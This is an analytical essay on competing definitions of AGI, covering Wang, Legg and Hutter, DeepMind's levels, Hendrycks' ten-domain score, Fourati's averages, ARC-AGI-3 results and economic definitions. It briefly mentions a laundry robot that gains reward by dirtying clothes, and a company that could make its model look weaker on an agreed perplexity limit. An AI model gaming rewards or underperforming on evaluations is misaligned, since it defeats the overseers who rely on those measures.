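"General" is ambiguous. Wang lists four things it could mean. A general system could be one that can solve every problem (which no AGI researcher has proposed), every problem that humans can solve, or every computable problem, or it could be one that can *try* any problem it can represent. The last reading has little to do with how much a system can already do.

**Parity.** Anyone who claims human-level ability has to say which humans. Goertzel told Musser that Astra did only things he could do himself, though it did them faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first remark sounds rather like parity with an AI researcher rather than an average adult. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also compares machines with the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, which is a much higher standard.

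**Learning.** In 2007 Wang and Goertzel wrote that an AGI must have the potential to solve any problem "given proper experience", but need not already be able to solve all kinds of problems. A newborn child has roughly that potential, though it lacks broad abilities and cannot do a job. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, criticizes language models for needing so much text. He says a truly intelligent system would have read far less than we have and would learn much better. Someone with that view could accept everything Agüera y Arcas says about the range of the models and still deny that they are AGI.

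**Autonomy** may mean working without supervision or deciding what is worth doing. An agent that spends a week carrying out its instructions unsupervised is autonomous only in the first sense. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that most accounts treat intelligence as skill in reaching whatever goals are given. One could instead count the ability to question a goal as part of intelligence.

**Paid work.** In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed measuring progress in AI by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. A programmer with an AI assistant is a true borderline case, because we may know exactly who wrote which line of code and still not know whether the machine has done two people's jobs or helped one person do three people's jobs.

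**A transformed era.** People who talk about life "after AGI" are using the term for a date, not a property of a system. Gubrud expected machines of this kind, together with molecular manufacturing, to eliminate wage labour and global markets. A machine that met the other five descriptions but never left the laboratory would not start such an era. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, which leaves it unclear what this use of the word applies to.

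### Wang and Chen apply Carnap's tests

"Intelligence" is probably the vaguest word in the phrase, and two authors have used Carnap's four tests to choose a definition of it. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, wanted a definition that would guide people building a thinking machine. He therefore considered a definition fruitful if it sets a clear goal for research and specifies which features of the human mind designers should reproduce.

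Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, describes a human H and a computer C by what each perceives over time (P), its internal states (S) and its actions (A). Every definition of AI then amounts to a way in which C should resemble H. Writing ≈ for "is similar to", he finds five:

- **Structure:** P_C ≈ P_H, S_C ≈ S_H and A_C ≈ A_H. The computer goes through the same states as a brain.
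- **Behaviour:** P_C ≈ P_H and A_C ≈ A_H. Only the outward record has to match, as in Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation.
- **Capability:** for some problems, the computer's solution resembles a human's.
- **Function:** the computer performs particular operations, such as planning or learning, in the way a human does.
- **Principle:** A_C = F_C(P_C), A_H = F_H(P_H) and F_C ≈ F_H. The rule F, which leads from a whole history of experience to a whole history of action, is similar in both.

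Wang finds the first two too centred on humans, since an intelligent alien would fail Turing's test. Definitions by capability are faulty because nobody can say which problems require intelligence. If all problems require it, AI is just another name for computing. If only the problems that machines can't yet solve require it, a problem stops counting once a machine solves it. Definitions by function have split the field into parts that don't fit together.

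Wang defines intelligence by a principle, the capacity to adapt to one's environment while working "with insufficient knowledge and resources". This means that the system has limited processing power and that new tasks may arrive at any moment, on any subject. An ordinary program that follows a fixed procedure has no intelligence on this definition, however useful it is, and neither does a machine that finds the best answer by checking every possibility.

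This choice of definition can make the forecast of superintelligence nearly certain or barely meaningful, without any change in the facts about computers. If intelligence is a set of solvable problems, machines will almost inevitably surpass us, because their set keeps growing and ours hardly does. If it is a principle that we understood well enough to build into a machine, the machine may solve more problems than we can, but it remains comprehensible. Wang concludes that his definition leaves no room for an intelligence beyond our understanding.

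Monett, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *Special Issue "On Defining Artificial Intelligence"*, collected replies to Wang from more than a dozen researchers, including Legg. Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, objected that Wang had defined only intelligence, not AI, and had offered a theory of it rather than a definition. The second objection is not very damaging in Carnap's terms, since temperature is a good explicatum largely because of the theory that came with it. Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, praised the definition but wanted success at tasks to count for somewhat more, as it does when we call an animal or a human expert intelligent. This seems right, because Wang counts an adjustment as adaptive if it follows from past experience, even when it makes things worse, so a system could be highly intelligent by his definition and bad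 at everything. The definition may still suit someone designing a learning machine, but it would be of little use to a regulator.

Wang says that no working definition is correct, although some are better than others, and that researchers will weight the four tests differently. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) shows how much the weighting can matter. Joseph Chen, of the University of Tokyo, took the same tests from Carnap by way of Wang, but wanted a definition for comparing humans fairly with AI systems. He therefore judged fruitfulness by whether intelligence can be tested at reasonable cost and whether the results reflect real-world performance.

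Chen examined six definitions of intelligence: scoring well on IQ tests, solving complex problems, maximizing reward, adapting to an environment, learning efficiently and predicting accurately. IQ scores are exact, but they leave out infants and animals, and an AI system may do well because its training data contained similar questions. "Complex" has no exact meaning across humans and machines. Solving problems also depends on more than the mind. A person controlling a powerful robot can solve more problems than they could without it, but is no more intelligent. A laundry robot that maximizes reward might dirty clean clothes to be rewarded for washing them again.

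Prediction did best, and Chen extended it into the "Extended Predictive Hypothesis", according to which intelligence is the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from the prediction. Suppose two people foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less oil until the price falls, while the other reserves the olive presses cheaply and rents them out when demand peaks. Their predictions are equally good, but Chen considers the second person more intelligent.

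Chen also concludes that the AI agents now in wide commercial use don't count as intelligent, because they make no spontaneous predictions or gain nothing from them. This is awkward for a definition meant to make comparison possible, since a commercial agent could surely take Chen's own proposed test and get a score. In that test, humans and machines are put in a simulated world and asked when to hang out the washing, and the measure is how wet it is at the end. The case for exactness is weak too. Chen argues that the definition captures more of how humans predict, but that supports its similarity, not its exactness, and "benefit" looks no more exact than "complex", the word that counted against an earlier candidate.

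So two authors used the same four tests on much the same question and chose different answers. This is not very surprising, since one wanted to build a machine and the other wanted to rank machines against people. Neither answer settles what AGI is, because both concern "intelligence", and several of the six uses of "AGI" depend on something else.

### Clear from far away

In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared AGI with "the Bay Area". On this comparison, people can agree on the direction of a vague goal while it is far away and still disagree later about whether they have reached it. Someone driving from New York to the Bay Area doesn't need to know its exact boundary, because every candidate lies in the same direction. The passengers may start to argue about whether they are there yet around Vacaville, an hour or so short of San Francisco, but none of them has misused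 the term, which was precise enough for most of the trip.

Some of the history fits this. Deep Blue had neither breadth nor the ability to learn, so nobody in 2002 had to choose between those criteria to decide whether it was AGI. It didn't qualify under any of the six uses. People began to disagree seriously about particular systems only once there were systems that met some of the descriptions but not others.

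The rival view is that the word never referred to one thing. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that people lack an agreed definition because their values conflict, and calling behaviour intelligent partly expresses approval of it. People disagree about whether physical work should count, whether the standard is one person or a whole society, and whether a machine should be able to reject its orders. These disagreements are about what is worth building, and they existed long before anyone was close to building it. The researchers at the 2006 workshop had no common definition, and Wang argues that progress towards one of his five aims need not be progress towards another.

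I think this view is nearer the truth, though it can be taken too far. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that many of the choices they describe are differences of emphasis and not mutually exclusive. Almost everyone would call a machine AGI if it were a clear case in all six rows of the table, just as almost everyone agrees that Oakland is in the Bay Area. But Irving's comparison suggests that further progress will settle the disagreement, and it will do so only if the six things in the table arrive together. In 2023, AI systems had broad abilities but still could not do arithmetic reliably. People who agree now that AI is heading toward AGI may find, as it gets closer, that they meant different things by the term.

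This ambiguity makes old predictions hard to score. Someone who wrote in 2010 that AGI would arrive by 2030 didn't need to choose among the six meanings, but anyone scoring that forecast now does, and can't tell from the word alone which one the forecaster had in mind.

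## How good are definitions of AGI that measure ability?

Several groups of researchers define AGI by what a system can do or learn, regardless of the work it replaces or the money it earns. They try to measure breadth of ability, parity with humans or the ability to learn. Most of their definitions yield a grade or a number, as a thermometer does for warmth. Deciding whether a system is AGI also requires a threshold on that scale, and not all of these researchers give one.

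### Universal intelligence

The most mathematical of these definitions is nearly twenty years old. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went through what psychologists and AI researchers had written about intelligence and condensed it into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Shane Legg is the researcher who suggested the name AGI to Goertzel, and Marcus Hutter had developed a theory of ideal learning machines. They turned the phrase into a formula:

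Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- **π** is the agent, meaning any rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. Chess is one, and so is a game of guessing how many of two tossed coins will land heads.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
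- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ.
- **K(μ)** is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some fixed "reference machine", which is roughly a choice of programming language.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit in the shortest program halves it.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simple ones because intelligent people also favour simple explanations. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a polynomial that fits all four numbers gives 58.

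The formula gives sensible results in simple cases. Deep Blue gets a lot of reward at chess, but chess has little weight because describing it takes a fairly long program, and Deep Blue gets little reward anywhere else. A crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher. This fits the judgement that Deep Blue was not a general intelligence.

Legg and Hutter's definition matches the other things people mean by AGI less closely. Nobody knows what a human would score. Legg and Hutter suspect that a human might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain specializes in handling the human senses. They also don't name a score at which general intelligence begins, so under their definition one system can be more intelligent than another, but calling a system AGI has no meaning until somebody adds a threshold.

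The score is also impossible to calculate, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter answer that a definition is not a test, and they use randomness as a comparison. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a certain list of tests, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter think it is better to define the concept cleanly and accept that every test of it is imperfect. That is a good answer for a theorist, but a court would need a test. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) tries to build one and describes the task as far from straightforward.

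A more damaging objection is that the choice of reference machine can reverse the ranking of agents, even though switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed this. For example, in an environment where the first move decides everything, an agent that goes left might receive the full reward forever and one that goes right might receive nothing. A permissible set of weights gives this environment 99.9% of the total. With those weights, every agent that starts by going left scores above 0.999 and every agent that starts by going right scores below 0.001, whatever their other abilities.

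Leike and Hutter use the same trick to prove something more general. For any routine a computer can follow, they build an environment that cuts off all reward as soon as the agent departs from it. With a suitable reference machine, the routine then scores arbitrarily close to the maximum, even if it is "do nothing". AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, gets the highest possible score when measured with its own reference machine, but can score near the minimum with another. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

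Legg and Hutter expected simple reference machines to largely agree about highly intelligent agents, and Leike and Hutter accept that the machines in their proofs are unnatural. One would like to rule out such machines, but nobody has managed to say what makes a machine natural. The physicist Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily other machines can simulate them, and found that the calculation has no stable answer. Requiring that one machine can imitate another with few extra bits doesn't help much either, because Leike and Hutter can bring a chosen routine within a thousandth of the maximum using a machine that needs only ten extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. The same difficulty arose with the sixteen futures, where the order of two definitions could depend on weights that the facts didn't fix.

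Universal intelligence has been fruitful in Carnap's original sense because it supports theorems, though some of them count against it. Theorists had valued AIXI partly because it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every agent has this property.

### Grades instead of a line

*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, replaced the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI with a grid that rates systems by performance and classes them as narrow or general. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), an "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system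 outperforms everyone. A general system has to reach its level on most tasks. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is a narrow Virtuoso.

This grid of levels is modeled on the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars, on which a car can have some automation without being driverless. The grid makes a claim about AGI more informative if the speaker names a level. Every system that reaches the Expert level also reaches the Competent level, so "this is Expert AGI" rules out everything that "this is Competent AGI" rules out, and more. But the word "AGI" alone becomes less informative, because the lowest general level is already called "Emerging AGI" and includes the chatbots of 2023. If a contract says only "AGI", the grid doesn't determine which level it means.

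Readers disagree about where the grid places existing systems. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel report that the systems of about 2024 reach only "Emerging AGI". *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that Morris and colleagues placed current systems at "Competent" narrow AI and not at any level of genuine AGI. A language model may well belong in both squares, because it can be competent at a few tasks and perform like an unskilled person on many others. According to *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level. The same system may therefore be general at one level and narrow at the next.

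"Most tasks" and "skilled adults" also need explicating. Suppose ten adults in a hundred play chess seriously, and a program can beat five of them and all of the other ninety. The program is at the 50th percentile of skilled adults and the 95th percentile of all adults, so it is Competent or Expert depending on which group one uses. Aguilera Briones also finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs further specification, and that there is no fixed procedure for changing the levels or the choice of tests, but credits the framework with stating exactly what role autonomy plays, which is to describe how people use a system and not how intelligent it is.

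It is odd for a framework to have five or six grades of performance but only two of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel made this criticism and proposed five levels of generality instead. Their change would remove the sharp division between a system that just falls short of succeeding on most tasks and one that just manages it.

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. The paper proposes giving people and AI systems the same tasks under the same conditions,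 with questions that no developer has seen and an outside party to check the results. Evaluators then report the percentage of people whom the system outperforms on each faculty, but don't add the ten results together.

The newer comparison would use a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, whereas the same company's 2023 comparison used skilled adults. The chess program above would therefore rank near the 95th percentile in the newer comparison and at the 50th in the older one.

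Burnell and colleagues don't say which profile amounts to AGI, but they describe one that people might be tempted to call AGI, in which the system is above the human median in all ten faculties. They write that such a system matches the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. That is true of each faculty taken alone, but the half may be different people each time. If the ten faculties varied independently, only one person in 1,024 would be below the median in all of them, and the same share would be above it in all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, so the true shares are larger. Still, at least half of all adults, and probably many more, are not above the median in every faculty, so defining general intelligence this way would exclude most people, who are its clearest examples.

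So far, the framework is mostly a plan for a measure. Burnell and colleagues say that metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition lack good tests, and that many existing tests are public, so developers may have trained models on them. They also leave open how much each faculty matters in practice.

### Ten domains and a percentage

Another definition, from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), gives both a total score and a threshold. A system counts as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper bases its account of what such an adult can do on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the classification of human abilities behind most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory over a century using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of test scores that rise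 and fall together.

Hendrycks and colleagues take ten broad abilities from the theory and make each worth up to ten points. A system that scores 100 counts as AGI. The tasks include calculus, remembering yesterday's conversation, repeating a rhythm and drawing circles with a mouse.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
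| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

In another version of the paper, GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, scores 58. The project site of Hendrycks and colleagues lists totals for these two models but not for the stronger models of 2026.

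Of the definitions that measure ability, this one is probably closest to what people mean by parity with a human. It requires breadth, specifies which human to compare against, and leaves out physical skill, as most recent usage does. It also settles a dispute from 2023, since a model that scores 27 points is clearly not AGI under this definition, however many topics it can discuss.

It misclassifies some people, though. A deaf adult would lose all ten points for auditory processing and two more for auditory working memory, but nobody doubts that deaf people have general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues also explain that 100 points represents someone who has mastered every tested ability, which is more than a college degree implies. Plenty of well-educated adults would fall short, and so would a machine exactly as able as one of them. The score is therefore stricter than the sentence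 it is meant to make precise, so a machine could score below 100 and still be AGI in the sense of that sentence.

The total score is less exact than it looks. To keep developers from simply training on the answers, Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. They acknowledge that different people grading the results by hand may arrive at different totals, and that equal weights are one reasonable choice among many.

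The theory behind the score may be less fruitful for machines than for people. Fourati (2025) notes in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others. A psychologist can therefore infer a good deal about untested abilities from a few tests. The same inference is not safe for GPT-5, which has full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories. The ten separate scores are still useful because they show engineers where a system is weak. They also expose what Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions", such as feeding a model an enormous text at every turn to make up for its inability to remember.

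### One set of scores, several totals

Fares Fourati, a researcher at the Saudi university KAUST, objects to adding up the scores because a strength in one domain can then make up for a complete failure in another. Hendrycks and colleagues had already warned that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommended publishing the whole profile along with the total.

Fourati wants a single number that punishes imbalance. Write s₁ to s₁₀ for the ten scores as fractions of the maximum. Their power mean with exponent p is

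M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p).

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, weak scores count for more. At p = 0 the formula is undefined, so the geometric mean replaces it, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the worst scores. Fourati prefers to average M(p) over all exponents from −1 to 1.

For GPT-5 he starts from the version with 58 points. The ordinary average is 58%, the geometric mean is 16% and the average over exponents is 24%. For GPT-4 the figures are 27%, 0% and 7%. GPT-5 was therefore more than halfway to AGI by the first method but not by the other two, although all three use the same ten scores.

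These figures also depend on a constant unrelated to GPT-5's performance. A single score of zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a small floor of 10⁻⁶. GPT-5 has one zero among its ten scores. Raising the floor to 10⁻³ makes the product of the scores 1,000 times larger. The geometric mean is the tenth root of that product, so it almost doubles, from 16% to 31%. GPT-4 has four zeros, so its geometric mean rises by a factor of almost 16.

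| Floor | GPT-4, geometric mean | GPT-5, geometric mean | GPT-5 divided by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.01% | 8% | about 540 |
| 10⁻⁶ (Fourati's choice) | 0.2% | 16% | about 68 |
| 10⁻³ | 3.7% | 31% | about 8.5 |
| 10⁻² | 9.3% | 39% | about 4.3 |

The average over exponents is less sensitive. Raising the floor from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ moves it from 24% to about 29%.

Fourati describes the floor as the lowest ability that the tests can detect, and says that one in a million is small enough not to affect the results. But no test with a few dozen questions could distinguish an ability of one in a million from one of one in a thousand, so on his own interpretation the floor should be much higher. The geometric mean is also very sensitive to grading. If a generous grader gave GPT-5 one point out of ten for storing memories, its ordinary average would rise from 58% to 59%, while its geometric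 mean would rise from 16% to 50%.

Fourati supports his preferred figure of 24% by noting that it is closer than 58% to GPT-5's score of between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult test of abstract reasoning. This is weak evidence, because his figure and the test score measure different things on unrelated scales. It would be stronger if the two rose together across many models.

The choice among these averages affects claims about progress, such as "halfway to AGI" or "twice as close as last year". Such claims have a definite meaning only after someone has chosen an exponent and a floor. The choice doesn't affect whether a system is AGI, because every power mean is 100% if all ten scores are 100%, and lower if any score is lower. Claims about the profile of scores, such as that GPT-5 matches an educated adult in mathematics and can't store memories, don't depend on the exponent or the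 floor.

### Learning new games

The AI researcher François Chollet rejects the idea that tests of this kind measure intelligence at all. His argument, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* summarizes it, is that a test score shows skill, and a developer can buy skill with enough training data without giving the system any general ability to reason. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In outline, leaving out several refinements, a system's intelligence over a range of tasks is the average of

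(skill reached × difficulty of generalizing to the task) / (prior knowledge + experience).

Suppose two people reach the same level of skill at an unfamiliar card game, one after ten hands and the other after a thousand. The first learned far more efficiently and so, by this definition, showed more intelligence. Deep Blue scores low because its programmers supplied so much of its knowledge of chess.

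Chollet's definition is an explicatum for the ability to learn, and it fits badly with some other uses of "AGI". A machine that could do every job, but had needed the records of a million careers to learn how, would be highly skilled but might still score low. Most people would surely call it AGI. The formula's denominator is also hard to calculate for a language model, because nobody knows how to measure what the model learned from trillions of words or how much of that is relevant to a particular task. Chollet's full version defines these quantities with the same uncomputable notion of program length that Legg and Hutter used.

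ARC-AGI, the series of tests that grew out of Chollet's work, is meant to avoid the problem by using tasks that need little prior knowledge. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into small, unfamiliar games without instructions. The system has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in March 2026, people could solve all of the games, and the leading AI models scored under 1%.

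By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the lower score comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves, which is the same for every company's models. The higher score comes from an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. The gap remained in November, when GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on an adapted one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up, so which of the two models ranks higher depends on which Astra score one uses.

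The standard harness treats all models alike, but it discards this model's earlier reasoning, which a human player would remember from move to move. The adapter keeps that reasoning, but the score then measures the model and the adapter together. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose the parts and testers may not be able to separate them. They admit that a model would then count as more intelligent when someone wrote better software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. A test of memory would also become a test of internet search if the system could look things up. They say that the people in the comparison should at least have the same tools.

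A definition of AGI can use either the standard or the adapted set-up, as long as it specifies which. Suppose a contract defined AGI as a score of at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 but didn't specify the set-up. "GPT-6.2 Astra is AGI" would be true with the adapted set-up and false with the standard one, and no further facts about the model could settle whether it met the definition.

The same uncertainty arises when a company has several models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that AGI had perhaps arrived with GPT-6 Astra. Within days of that statement, the company released a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A stronger internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had put it into a form that a computer could check. AGI Society points out that Astra can't necessarily do what several systems can do together.

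ARC-AGI-3 captures part of Chollet's definition, because it records how many actions a system needs. GPT-6 Astra used fewer than the median human on 96% of the levels. But the benchmark counts only actions taken during the test, whereas Chollet's definition also counts everything a system learned beforehand against it. ARC Prize itself warns that a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI.

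### Predicting text

OpenAI's leaders have proposed a much simpler measure, more to set limits on AI than to declare that AGI has arrived. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before it passed each limit, and the limits would change over time. The measure, suggested by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity.

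Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability p to the word that actually comes next. Its perplexity over the passage is

2^(average of −log₂ p).

The exponent is the average number of bits of information per word, on the logarithmic measure that Carnap and Bar-Hillel used. If the model gives four successive words the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, they carry 1, 2, 2 and 3 bits. The average is 2, so the perplexity is 2², or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1.

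The idea of judging machines in this way is older than OpenAI. A program that predicts text well can also compress it, and Legg and Hutter discussed Matt Mahoney's proposal to replace the Turing test with a text compression test. In 2007 the best programs needed about 1.5 bits per character of English and people needed about 1, which correspond to perplexities of about 2.8 and 2 per character. Legg and Hutter were not convinced that a powerful compressor would easily become a general intelligence. They also noted that a young child knows a great deal about getting around in the world, but that hardly any of this knowledge would help compress an encyclopedia.

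Perplexity is by far the simplest of these measures. It is also exact, once people agree on the passage and on whether to count words, characters or the fragments a model divides text into. It even meets Carnap's demand for laws. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) reports that a model's error in predicting text falls in a regular way as its size, training data and computing power increase.

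Kaplan nevertheless argued against relying on perplexity. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which Anthropic published on 4 December, he gave the company's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Such practice can make a model much better at writing software or running experiments without making it better at predicting ordinary prose, so a company could keep increasing what its model can do without changing its perplexity score.

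The laws that make perplexity attractive relate it to the resources that go into a model. A limit on how far AI may exceed people needs a measure related to the model's output, and Kaplan's objections are strongest on this point. Perplexity could also be gamed in an unusual way. Companies normally want high scores on tests of ability, so evaluators look for models that have seen the answers. A company close to an agreed limit would instead want its model to look weaker, and could make it slightly worse at predicting the chosen passages without changing anything else.

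## How good are definitions of AGI by economic effect?

A developer can train a model on the kinds of questions a test contains, but doing a job that customers pay for is harder to fake. Some definitions of AGI therefore refer to work or to AI's effects on the economy, using things that governments already measure, such as jobs and wages. The best known is in OpenAI's April 2018 Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

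### The words of the Charter

Most of these words have more than one reading. "Highly autonomous" doesn't specify a degree of autonomy, and *The OpenAI Mission*, a 2019 post by OpenAI founders Brockman and Sutskever, uses "automated systems" instead. A translation program that waits for each sentence is automated, but hardly anyone would call it highly autonomous. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" and mentions neither autonomy nor work.

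"Systems" is plural, so a thousand separate programs, each built for one occupation, would fit the wording if together they outperformed people at most work, even though none of them could do a second job.

"Outperform humans" doesn't specify which humans, or whether cost matters. No single person could pass this test, because someone who is good at surgery is usually bad at plumbing and court interpreting. A machine exactly as capable as one person would therefore not be AGI, and neither would one that only equalled the best worker in every occupation. The test also depends on what tools the humans may use, because if they may use AI, the machine has to outperform people who are using the same machine.

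Whether a system can do "most" economically valuable work depends on how work is measured. Suppose an economy has 60 farm workers who earn $5,000 a year and 40 office workers who earn $20,000. A system that can do all the office work and none of the farm work covers 40% of the jobs but 73% of the wages. If one counts tasks instead, the share depends on how finely one divides the work. It is also unclear whether "economically valuable" work includes unpaid work, such as the cooking a restaurant cook does at home.

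The definition doesn't say which year's economy to use, either. Suppose the system takes over the office work at a hundredth of the price, and the office workers retrain as carers and guides. By the standards of the old economy, the system outperforms people at most valuable work. By the standards of the new one it doesn't, because office work is now so cheap that it accounts for little of people's spending, and most of the valuable work is care. If the comparison always uses the current economy, systems can keep falling short of AGI for as long as people find new things to pay one another for. If it uses a fixed year, a system may count as AGI while everyone still has a job.

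Finally, a definition can require that the system actually do the work or only that it be able to. For example, hospitals could leave an excellent diagnostic system unused because the law requires a doctor's signature. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of predictions about AGI, adopts a definition close to the Charter's but requires only ability, with the words "capable of performing". It also replaces "outperform" with work "at or above human level", so a machine that equals people can qualify, and adds "across a wide range of domains", which excludes a collection of programs for one part of the economy.

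By Carnap's tests, the Charter definition is simple and fairly similar to what people mean by AGI, since a system would need broad abilities to do most paid work. It is not very exact, but a mission statement only has to tell people roughly what a company is trying to build. However, the Charter also contains a promise that depends on the definition. OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A rival could easily be two years from a system that does most paid tasks and ten years from one that does most physical jobs, so whether OpenAI has to act depends on how "most work" is read. A stricter reading commits the company to less, as with the promises about the sixteen futures.

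### As large as the industrial revolution

Holden Karnofsky proposed a definition that relies more heavily on consequences. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he defined "transformative AI" roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was choosing causes for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, and wanted to know how many people a development might affect and how deeply.

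This definition doesn't require a system to have any particular ability. Karnofsky mentions a system that greatly increases surveillance by making it much cheaper to interpret large amounts of data. If that changed society enough, the system would be transformative, even if it could do nothing else.

"Comparable to the industrial revolution" is vague, but one could make it exact without mentioning what AI can do. A definition might require that AI cause world output per person to grow tenfold within twenty years. Statisticians could measure the growth, though they might disagree about whether AI caused it. The definition would not help an engineer decide whether to release a new model, because no test of the model could show whether the growth will follow.

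Karnofsky also gave a more detailed definition, which any one of three things would satisfy:

- AI systems could do everything that human scientists do in developing a technology that people later credit with such a transition.
- AI systems could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned over half of its wages.
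- A technology centred on AI, such as autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of such a transition.

The condition about jobs concerns only what the systems could do. It is more exact than the Charter's definition because it fixes the year, the cost and the unit. Karnofsky notes that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other. A system that could do most jobs would meet the detailed definition even if governments banned it and it never transformed anything.

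Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reports that most people who came across the rough definition misunderstood it, often taking it to mean something much smaller, perhaps because so many writers use "fourth industrial revolution" for lesser changes. To show the scale he had in mind, he charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. On his charts, the change that followed the industrial revolution is much larger than any that accompanied the Black Death or the two world wars.

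A definition by consequences also makes forecasts hard to check. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. Muehlhauser later explained that the effects need not have appeared by 2036, as long as they were more or less locked in by then. So transformative AI could exist in 2036 even if the world looks much the same. To check the forecast, somebody would have to judge whether that year's systems are going to transform the world, which again means judging what they can do.

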